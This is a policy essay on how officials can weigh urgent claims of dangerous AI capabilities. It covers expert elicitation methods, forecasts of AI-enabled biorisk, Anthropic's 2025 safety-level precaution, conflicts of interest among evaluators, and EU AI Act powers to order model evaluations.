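Test scores don't directly measure how much damage an AI could cause. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the damage from one kind of attack, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. The estimate uses six inputs: how many people have relevant training, what share of them could make a virus, how many would be stopped, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would then die.

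Righetti considers AI that lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. In this scenario, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. That adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion. The 1.0% figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records, gave a median estimate of 0.6%.

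The $100 billion already accounts for most years passing without an attack, so an official should multiply it only by the probability that the model has the capability, not also by the probability of an attack. If the probability that the model has the capability is 2.7%, a safeguard that removed all of the added risk would be worth up to $2.7 billion a year. If Righetti's figure were ten times too high, the safeguard would be worth up to $270 million a year, which might still justify the cost of filters but not the cost of withdrawing a popular model.

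### Asking experts for probabilities

Officials often have to get the starting probability from experts. In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to sway the rest. But organizers often aim for agreement, and *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* criticizes both Delphi and committees for forcing it. A group pressured into agreement may look more certain than its members are.

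The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a newer version of Delphi that doesn't require agreement:

1. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, and says how likely the truth is to fall within that range.
2. A facilitator adjusts the ranges to the same level of confidence and shows everyone the anonymous answers.
3. The experts discuss the evidence and what the question means.
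4. Each expert privately gives a final answer.
5. The facilitator averages the answers.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of this with 76 people and 14 questions about future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, 13 of which could later be scored. Experience, qualifications and self-rated expertise did not usefully predict who would be accurate, and the most accurate people weren't the ones their peers had recommended. After discussion, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true answer about 77% of the time, up from 69% before discussion.

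Some of the benefit came from clearing up simple mistakes. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per survey tow, realized the error during the discussion and changed the estimate to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Hemming and colleagues had no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion, so part of the improvement may have come just from asking people to think again.

The exercise took five weeks by email, but Hemming and colleagues think a funded team could do it in a two-day workshop. Groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 people who finished, so an emergency panel needn't be large. About a quarter of the participants dropped out, so the organizers should invite 10 to 12.

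### Weighting experts by their record

IDEA usually gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed" questions, whose answers the organizers know but the experts don't.

For each question, an expert gives a low, middle and high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. With N questions, the mismatch between these expected shares (p) and the observed shares (s) is

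T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

The accuracy score uses a standard approximation to estimate the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. An informativeness score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cut-off. Organizers usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score.

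Here is an invented example with ten seed questions and a cut-off of 0.05. The second column shows how many true answers fell in each of the four intervals, from lowest to highest.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 54% |
| B | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 46% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.4 | 0.004 | 0 |

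C gives the narrowest ranges, but they missed the true value six times out of ten. Suppose the panel wants to know whether a model would succeed in more than half of its attempts at a simulated attack. A's forecast implies a 10% chance, B's 30% and C's 90%. The combined estimate is 43% with equal weights and about 19% with Cooke's weights. If the threshold for a precaution were 25%, the government would act under equal weights but not under Cooke's.

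### Do the weights help?

Cooke's weights beat equal weights in most validation studies, including 44 of 45 early ones, but the usual comparison favors them by design. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that researchers in those early studies judged the winner by accuracy multiplied by informativeness, the same formula that sets Cooke's weights. Many comparisons also test the weights on the questions used to set them.

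*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) describes a harder trial, in which the World Health Organization used the method to estimate the sources of foodborne disease, with 72 experts working remotely in five languages. Cooke's performance weights beat equal weights in 69% of 112 overlapping panels, compared with 97% of 33 other studies. Only four of the 72 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05. Equal weighting still produced acceptable accuracy, but with much wider ranges. The paper cites other work in which performance weights also did better on questions held back for testing. Cooke co-wrote much of this research, including the WHO study.

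An emergency panel may get much of the benefit without seed questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared ways of reaching a single prediction, using answers from 530 experts. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights did 46% better than combining only their middle values. Adding performance weights, which require seed questions, brought the improvement to 65%. So if there's no time to write good seed questions, the panel should at least ask for ranges.

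Weighting experts can also go badly wrong. Colson, Megiddo and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, note that a single expert gets all the weight in about a third of applications. On their Spanish panel, no expert was statistically accurate, and neither kind of weighting produced a good combined forecast.

Seed questions about AI could be especially hard to choose. Calleo shows that when the answers share a common cause, one surprise can make a good expert miss many questions at once. In simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. If all ten seed questions were about one new model's test scores, an expert who underestimated that model might miss every one. The organizers should use unpublished results from several models and different kinds of test, including some studies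 of people.

### How well have experts forecast AI risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of troubleshooting questions that SecureBio uses.

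Most participants didn't expect AI to match such a team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, so by the participants' own reasoning the higher risk estimate already applied.

The study also roughly indicates how well precautions might work. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. The figure fell to 0.4% if the models were also better protected against misuse and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The precautions would therefore remove about 89% of the added risk, which raises the C/L threshold by about an eighth. The experts were guessing about measures that nobody had tested together, so the real effect could be much smaller.

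Forecasters later made a mistake in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. Their median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. The virologists, a group of only 17, were the furthest off, with a median of 40%. People chosen for their forecasting records had a median of 16%.

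In the two surveys, people expected a model to take longer to pass a test than it did, and they overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. Making every expert estimate more pessimistic, or more optimistic, would correct one error and worsen the other. Learning the trial's result lowered the median forecast of an outbreak only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters behind these medians also disagreed widely. Before the trial's results came out, a quarter of them put the annual risk of a major human-caused outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. A precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent is worthwhile at 1% but not at 0.005%. In such a case, officials should see the whole range and know whether their decision depends on which experts they believe.

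### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic had to act on an incomplete answer when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its safety policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use weapons of mass destruction. The policy required the same protections if Anthropic had not shown that a model was sufficiently far below that threshold, so the company had already decided how to handle an unclear result.

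Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the result was unclear. Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stood in for weapons work, and some outside testers said it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic was still evaluating whether the new protections were necessary, but it had begun preparing them after releasing Sonnet 3.7 so that they would be ready before the company was sure it needed them.

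The main protection was a set of filters that checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards for finding ways around the filters, gave exemptions to vetted users and strengthened security against theft of the model. The filters sometimes blocked legitimate work and needed what the company called moderate extra computing power. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

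Anthropic published neither a probability nor a dollar cost, so outsiders can't check its decision against the C/L rule. But the precaution was narrow and removable, and the possible loss was enormous, so a fairly small probability of that loss would have justified the precaution.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the protections had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. Quick biology tests still hadn't settled how risky its newer models were, and the company acknowledged that this uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. This roughly fits the rule, since evidence that justifies a modest precaution may be far too weak to justify a burdensome one.

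### Can "cannot rule out" justify anything?

Critics can fairly object that nobody can rule out a dangerous capability in any strong model, so the phrase could justify restricting all of them. When Anthropic made its decision, the evidence on biological risk was thin. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had found the existing studies "nascent, often speculative in nature," or limited in their methods and transparency. The C/L rule has a similar weakness. Even a one-in-a-million chance of an imagined $100 trillion loss would justify spending $100 million, and nobody can reliably tell one in a million from one in a billion.

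The phrase "cannot rule out" can also support releasing a model, because nobody can rule out that withholding it will leave hospitals exposed to an attack it would have helped them stop.

A reasonable reply is that officials should ask for more evidence as a precaution becomes more expensive or harder to undo. Here are some invented figures for a danger that would do $10 billion of damage in a year:

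| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented if the danger is real | Probability needed | Can officials undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the release by a week | $5 million | $200 million | 2.5% | Easily |
| Filter dangerous requests | $100 million | $5 billion | 2% | Easily |
| Withdraw the model for a year | $1 billion | $9 billion | 11% | Partly, since customers may leave |
| Destroy the model | $6 billion | $10 billion | 60% | No |

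With the quick test described earlier, a negative result leaves the probability at 2.7%, which is high enough to justify the delay and the filters but not withdrawal. A positive result raises it to 31%, which would also justify withdrawal but not destruction. Officials should judge each step by what it adds to the precautions already in place. With the filters running, withdrawal would cost $1 billion and prevent only another $4 billion in losses, so the threshold for withdrawal would rise from 11% to 25%.

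Anthropic did not apply the phrase to Claude Sonnet 4, which it tested alongside Opus 4 and judged to be well below the threshold. Its promise to reconsider the protections would have been more useful if the company had also said what result would let it remove them.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers set a limit beforehand and test whether the effect is smaller than that, instead of reporting that they found no significant effect. Suppose the limit had been a fivefold uplift. When the researchers who ran Active Site's trial pooled its results, the upper end of the 95% credible interval for AI's effect on a typical task was about 2.6 times the success rate without AI. They chose that analysis after seeing the data, but it is still some evidence against a fivefold uplift for novices using mid-2025 models on those tasks, though it does not rule out a doubling.

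## How do conflicts of interest affect an urgent review?

A conflict of interest exists when someone judging a question stands to gain from a particular answer. It doesn't prove that the person is biased or wrong, but officials with only a few days to decide have little time to check. The people who know an AI model best also tend to work for its developer, test it at the developer's invitation, or sell a competing product.

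### Who gains from which answer?

The usual worry is that a developer will play a danger down, but nearly everyone involved could also gain from the opposite answer.

| Party | Why it might exaggerate the danger | Why it might play the danger down |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | A frightening claim advertises a powerful model | Restrictions cost sales, and admissions help people who sue |
| An outside evaluator | A striking result attracts attention and donors | The developer controls access and may be paying |
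| A safety group | Alarm supports its campaigns and fundraising | It may need the developer's cooperation on other work |
| A rival developer | Restrictions on a competitor help its own sales | The same restrictions may reach its own models next |
| A security company | Worried customers buy protection | It may want to show that its own tools do as well |
| A government | A threat can justify new powers | It may want the industry's investment, or want to use the capability itself |

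Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview was both a warning and an advertisement, so people could find a motive in it to support almost any theory. Motives matter most when nobody else can check the evidence. AISLE, the startup that said small models could recognize the flaws Anthropic showcased, is also in the business of finding flaws, but anyone can repeat its test. Outsiders can't repeat the session in which two pandemic scientists questioned GPT-6.2 Astra, so who chose and paid those scientists matters more.

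Evaluators' interests matter especially because governments rely on evaluators to check everyone else. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, note that outside testing usually happens because a developer has agreed to it or commissioned and paid for it. Either way, the developer largely controls the terms. Even an evaluator that refuses payment depends on the developer for access to its next model. The forum essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* goes further and argues that evaluators sometimes have reason to side with AI companies against regulation.

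Social ties and shared beliefs can also influence evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on the close overlap between evaluators and developers' staff, who share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Two evaluators with no money at stake could therefore make the same mistake.

Indirect funding is also easy to miss. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) includes patient and consumer representatives on its drug advisory committees. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) notes that the FDA has given less attention to these members' ties to groups funded by drug companies than to scientists' conflicts of interest. A panel reviewing an AI claim could overlook similar ties if it asked a campaigner about personal income but not about the campaign's donors.

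### The WHO's secret committee of 2009

When a new H1N1 flu virus appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009, the WHO quickly convened an Emergency Committee but publicly named only its chair. *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) reports that the committee had 16 members and that the WHO said it withheld the other names to protect members from outside influence.

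On June 11, after consulting the committee, Director-General Margaret Chan declared a pandemic. The declaration activated vaccine contracts that governments had signed in advance, so drug companies stood to gain from it. The virus then caused far fewer deaths than many had feared. By July, critics were accusing the WHO of hurrying the declaration to help the industry. The WHO did not publish a reply until December 3. It had also invited suspicion in May by removing the phrase "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a web page about pandemics without explaining why.

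Cohen and Carter's article, a joint investigation by the *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, appeared in June 2010. Its strongest evidence concerned guidance that the WHO had published in 2004 on using vaccines and antiviral drugs in a pandemic. Fred Hayden wrote the part on antivirals while Roche, the maker of Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consulting. The scientists who wrote two other parts had also received money from drug companies. The scientists said that the WHO had required declarations of interest, but the WHO published none with the guidance and refused to release them to the journalists.

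Cohen and Carter had much less evidence about the Emergency Committee itself. They confirmed the names of three members besides the chair. One, Arnold Monto, had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from the vaccine maker GlaxoSmithKline in 2009. The other two said they had no personal conflicts, although one worked for a British institute that tests vaccines and deals closely with their manufacturers.

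The WHO published all the names on August 10, 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. Five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts, and the WHO had considered none serious enough to exclude them. Until the names were published, confidentiality agreements had prevented members from even saying that they served on the committee. Afterward, Britain's Health Protection Agency could speak for two of them, as Scrip's *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* reported. The secrecy had also hurt the WHO's vaccine advisers, whose names were public and who received abuse from journalists over decisions they hadn't made.

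An outside review committee published its findings in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). Its chair, Harvey Fineberg, had studied the American swine flu program of 1976. The reviewers interviewed WHO staff, advisers and drug company representatives, and read internal documents. They found no evidence of wrongdoing, or that commercial interests had influenced or tried to influence the WHO's decisions. The WHO had waited to declare a pandemic until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions. But the reviewers criticized the WHO for keeping the names secret, which "paradoxically fed suspicions," and for managing conflicts of interest too slowly.

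The review also had conflicts of interest. Cohen and Carter noted that 13 of its 29 members came from the roster of experts from which the WHO chose the Emergency Committee, and that the Emergency Committee's chair, John Mackenzie, was one of the reviewers. He later resigned from the review and gave evidence to it as a witness.

### Harm to the decision and harm to trust

Financial interests probably had little influence on the WHO's 2009 declaration of an H1N1 pandemic. The WHO's formal test for a pandemic was how widely the virus had spread. Laboratories in many countries could confirm this, so a biased adviser would have had little room to change the result.

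Weak evidence about the drugs left more room for bias in the 2004 guidance. In 1999 an FDA committee voted 13 to 4 against approving zanamivir, a drug similar to Tamiflu, although the agency approved it anyway. An official who assessed Tamiflu for European regulators told Cohen and Carter that its effects were "clear but not very impressive." Hayden was a main author of a Roche-sponsored study that claimed Tamiflu reduced hospital admissions by 60%, a result that independent reviewers later could not verify. In the guidance, he advised countries that wanted antivirals for a pandemic to stockpile them in advance. Nobody has shown that Roche's payments influenced the guidance, but people without such ties might well have been more cautious.

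Secrecy damaged trust in the declaration even though the reviewers found nothing wrong with how the WHO had made it. Publishing the members' names and interests in April 2009 would have taken almost no effort. The reviewers recommended that the WHO disclose this information when it proposes each member and let the public comment while the member serves a probationary period. An emergency panel can follow this advice without delay, because members can start work while people comment.

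### How much do financial ties change votes?

The best evidence comes from the FDA's drug committees, whose members vote on specific products. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied 1,379 members. The study covered 15 years and almost 16,000 votes from about 380 meetings, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund (2014), whose journal published it.

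Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favor as members with no ties. For those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were about five times as high. Pham-Kanter found no clear bias among members with ties to both the company and its competitors.

Suppose each member of a seven-member panel is equally likely to vote either way on a close question. If two members have ordinary exclusive ties to the company, each one's chance of voting for it rises from 50% to about 60%, and the chance of a majority in its favor rises to about 56%. If both are instead on the company's advisory board, the chance of a majority rises to about 71%. These figures assume that members vote independently, but a persuasive member with a conflict could also sway the others. When the evidence is clear, two biased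 votes will seldom change the result.

Other researchers have found smaller effects, or none that mattered in practice. An earlier FDA study found that excluding members with conflicts would not have changed the outcome of any meeting it examined. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reports that 80% of the consulting agreements in that study were worth $10,000 or less, and that the economist John Calfee took the results to mean that most leading doctors put their reputations ahead of money. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes another paper that found little practical effect on votes.

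Studies of written advice and research suggest that conflicts of interest have a moderate effect. The NHS's *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* summarizes a review of 21 studies covering guidelines, committee reports and opinion pieces. Documents whose authors had financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favor the drug or device they discussed (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44).

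Cochrane reviewers have compared industry-funded drug and device trials with independent ones. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that in the 2012 edition of their review, industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to have a positive outcome (1.21 to 1.44). If half of the independent studies were positive, about two-thirds of the industry-funded ones would be. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* says that a 2017 update, based on 75 studies, reached similar results.

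The Cochrane reviewers found that industry-funded trials scored about as well as others on standard measures of bias, but that their conclusions sometimes went further than the data justified. A checker should therefore read a developer's results separately from its summary of them.

None of this research proves that money changed anyone's mind. A company may hire experts who already like its product and pay for the trials most likely to succeed. The FDA also screens out some of the people with the most serious conflicts before a meeting, so its data can't show what they would have done.

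The figures may not transfer well to AI, either. A former employee of an AI company may hold shares worth far more than a $10,000 consulting fee. A drug company almost always wants a favorable answer, whereas an AI developer might want its model found dangerous, harmless, or dangerous but well protected. A checker can't correct for the developer's interest without knowing which answer the developer prefers.

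### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2021, President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which reviewed major cyber incidents. Its members came from government and the security industry. The industry members knew how large computer systems fail, but many worked for companies that might be victims, suppliers or competitors in the next case.

The board's 2024 report on a Chinese break-in at Microsoft shows how recusal can help. Heather Adkins, the deputy chair, was a security executive at Google, one of Microsoft's main competitors. She stepped aside, and Dmitri Alperovitch served as acting deputy chair. The board blamed the break-in on a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft. If a Google executive had helped lead the review, Microsoft could have dismissed that finding more easily.

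Recusal works only after a board has chosen a case. Biden's order had directed the board to begin with the Russian hacking campaign SolarWinds, but the board reviewed a flaw in widely used software instead. A SolarWinds review could have embarrassed both companies and government agencies. Whatever the reason for the change, recusing individual members would not have put SolarWinds back on the agenda. The board also couldn't force companies to hand over evidence, so it depended on the goodwill of those it was reviewing.

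In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the whole board, along with the members of the Department of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies. That June, Democratic senators were still asking the department to re-establish it.

Members of a panel that may have to embarrass a government need fixed terms and some protection against removal during a case. Strict rules about company ties would not have saved the Salt Typhoon review.

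### Who pays the testers, and who can edit their reports?

AI companies and the EU have taken quite different approaches to independence.

| Arrangement | Ties to developers | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | Works inside the company with access like an employee's | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Work inside the company within an agreed scope | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
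| The EU's scientific panel | Members can't have jobs or contracts with AI providers that could affect their independence | The panel's opinions are public unless they would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests |

Anthropic can't veto a report, which does limit its power, but even narrow redactions can remove the most important evidence, as they did from METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic. METR was at least able to tell readers about that loss. In an emergency, OpenAI's right to request a delay could matter more than redactions.

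Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a neutral authority should settle disputes over access, and that confidentiality rules should not let companies suppress important findings. The full report would go to the body that oversees the evaluators, while the public would get a shorter statement of the result and its limits. In an emergency, an official could read the full report on the day the testers finish it. In the public statement, the testers should say whether the omitted evidence makes the danger look greater or smaller, if they can do so without revealing a secret.

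Kalkar and colleagues also propose paying evaluators from a common fund. The fund's administrator would choose the experts who review a disputed finding, so the developer could not choose a friendlier firm. Evaluators would still need access to the developer's models, though, and might avoid offending a company whose next model they hope to test.

The EU's rules on jobs and contracts are the strictest of the three. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) applies its ban throughout a member's two-year term. Members must also declare any other interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant interests of close family. The Commission publishes these declarations with the members' names and résumés. Someone who left an AI company shortly before joining could still qualify, but the public could see the connection.

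The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from a developer's financial, managerial and operational influence. A score may work better than a pass or fail, because an evaluator that accepts free computing time is less dependent than one that gets most of its income from a single developer.

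### Could insurers do better?

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares AI evaluators with the credit-rating agencies that approved risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The companies that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies. An agency that was too strict could lose business to a more lenient one, so competition made the ratings worse. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, expects the same to happen if AI developers choose the organizations that certify them.

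Several US proposals would create licensed private verifiers. Supporters say the government could revoke the licenses of verifiers that are too lenient. Weil replies that a government able to recognize a bad technical judgment would have less need for private verifiers. He wrote in July that a California bill to set up such a system had failed, but Kalkar and colleagues report that the state enacted a version in September. The law lets organizations apply for official status but doesn't require developers to use them.

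Weil would make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a risk would pay for the damage, and one that overestimated it would lose customers to a more accurate competitor. An insurer could hire the same experts as any other verifier, but they would answer to a company that loses money when they are wrong. Weil's model is Underwriters Laboratories, the American safety-testing company, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment.

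One objection is that nobody has enough data to price the risks of advanced AI. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had a record of losses, and that they can charge more when a system is hard to evaluate. Another objection is that models change too quickly. Weil replies that policies could cover a developer's whole business for a year, with a new assessment after any major change.

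Weil acknowledges that extreme risks are a harder problem. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion. A $1 billion accident with a 1% annual chance would cost it an average of $10 million a year. A $1 trillion catastrophe with a 0.1% annual chance would cost society an average of $1 billion a year, but the insurer could never pay more than its $10 billion, so its average cost would again be $10 million. It would have no more reason to prevent the catastrophe than the accident. Weil therefore wants public oversight of extreme risks as well, and suggests making all the leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes.

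Insurance seems more promising for ordinary cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Even for cyberattacks, an insurer wouldn't be an ideal source of urgent public advice. Once it has sold a policy, it may prefer to handle a problem quietly, because publicity could lead to insurance claims. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones, which should help. But an annual policy will produce a quick answer only if it gives the insurer's testers the right to start work as soon as a serious capability claim appears.

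### Letting conflicted experts speak but not vote

Excluding everyone with a conflict could leave a panel without anyone who understands the system. Karl Nicholson, a scientist whose industry ties Cohen and Carter described, told them that excluding experts with such ties could deprive decision makers of important new information. The Searle Civil Justice Institute, which studied voting on FDA committees, notes concerns that strict limits could make the agency's decisions worse. The problem may be greater for AI. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors.

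Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove bias. Fineberg told Cohen and Carter that disclosure may be enough for a journal article, but not for expert judgment meant to influence policy. Barbara Mintzes, a researcher on drug promotion, suggested consulting experts with industry ties but keeping them off the committee that decides.

The best arrangement for an urgent AI review is probably to hear from people with conflicts of interest but exclude them from the decision. The developer's engineers would explain how they ran the model and answer questions, preferably in writing. People from a rival company or a safety group critical of the developer could then challenge their account. All of them would leave before the panel discussed its conclusion, and only members without a significant stake would vote. The EU's scientific panel can already do something similar by holding hearings with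 outsiders, whose names it must publish.

A witness can still mislead voting panel members who know less about the subject. The panel should ask for logs and repeatable tests wherever possible, and hear from at least two people with opposing interests. It could also show witnesses the factual part of its draft, without the verdict, and publish any corrections it accepts. A correction that the panel tested the wrong version of a model, for example, is just as useful when it comes from a witness with an interest in the outcome.

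Sometimes everyone with the necessary knowledge will have a conflict of interest. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes how the FDA has granted waivers when its need for an expert outweighed the potential conflict. A panel reviewing an AI claim could do the same, but it should publish its reason for the waiver and report the result with and without that expert's vote. If the results differ, officials will know that the conflicted expert's vote changed the outcome.

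Strong opinions need different treatment from financial conflicts. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* distinguishes these conflicts from "intellectual bias," which can arise when a member is already firmly convinced of something. Nearly everyone who knows enough to judge an AI danger will already have said something about it. Excluding them all would leave a poorly informed panel, so it makes more sense to choose members who disagree with one another and have each write down what evidence would change their mind.

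The panel should publish the names and interests of its members and witnesses when it starts work. David Salisbury, who chaired the WHO's vaccine advisers during the 2009 pandemic, thought secrecy could be justified when naming an adviser might put that person at risk, for instance in a discussion of bioterrorism. In such a case the panel could withhold the name but still disclose that one member is, say, a virologist who advised the developer until last year.

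## Who has the power to order an urgent check?

Even impartial testers need access to the model. The European Union's AI Act lets officials require that access, while Britain and the United States still rely largely on developers' consent.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the part of the AI Act that covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and can send it a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert. The Commission's website has the legal text, including *Article 90* on alerts, *Article 91* on demands for information, *Article 92* on evaluations and *Article 93* on measures against a model.

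### How the EU procedure works

1. Members of the panel can start preparing an alert on their own initiative. They need "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk," the category with the strictest duties. The alert has to give the facts, the reasons and a contact at the developer.
2. The panel votes. Under the European Commission's 2025 rules, an alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled.
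3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel has supplied it.
4. If the office decides to act, it first informs the European AI Board, which represents the member states. Otherwise it closes the alert.
5. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model or request measures against it. It has to consult the Board, and not just inform it, before an evaluation.

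Because an alert requires only suspicion, the panel could act on a credible claim before seeing the evidence behind it. Getting the votes may be harder. An alert needs a majority of all members, so if only 40 took part, more than three-quarters of them would have to agree. It might help that the panel's rules can allow a "silence procedure," in which members who don't object count as agreeing. The Commission pays members for tasks the AI Office has requested, but apparently not for an alert they prepare on their own initiative.

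Some members may want to see the developer's documents before they vote. A member whom the Commission has appointed to lead a task can request them with the support of a third of the panel (20 members). The AI Office then has another two weeks to consider the request, and the developer gets whatever time the Commission allows. Only the lead member and the contributors to the task, normally two, may read the documents, so the other 57 members would have to vote based on their colleagues' account of them.

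The European Commission has strong formal powers to test models. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows testers' access to include the model's weights and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, which would help keep their questions secret. It can appoint members of the scientific panel as testers directly, or choose other experts from a standing list. These rules took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

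A developer that refuses access risks a fine. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine, so in an emergency the fine is mainly a deterrent.

### How fast could it go?

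The AI Office's two weeks is the only fixed time limit in this sequence. The times below are assumptions about how quickly determined people could act, except for the four days of testing, which is how long SecureBio needed to produce its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Step | Time | Finished on | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the alert and collect 31 votes | 3 days | Day 3 | Members are unavailable or want documents first |
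| AI Office decides | 2 days | Day 5 | The office uses its full two weeks or asks for more information |
| Consult the Board and order access | 3 days | Day 8 | Member states want more time |
| Developer provides access | 2 days | Day 10 | The developer disputes that the law covers the model |
| Run existing tests | 4 days | Day 14 | No suitable test exists, or the results are unclear |

If the AI Office took its full two weeks, the tests would finish on day 26. If it asked for more information on the thirteenth day of that period and the panel took five days to answer, a new two-week period would begin, and the tests might not finish until day 44. The rules don't limit how often the office can ask.

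The Commission probably doesn't have to wait for the panel. Under Article 92, it may investigate systemic risks "in particular" after a qualified alert, which implies that it may also do so without one. Skipping the first two steps would cut the fast case to nine days. Consulting the Board could still slow the process. The Board met on November 18, and Risto Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, expects its next meeting in early March, so officials handling a scare in December would have to consult it between meetings.

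The Act may not cover some of the models that cause the most alarm. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that this exempts a model it has only tested internally. But the July 2026 rules let the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, so the drafters evidently expected the Commission to act before some releases.

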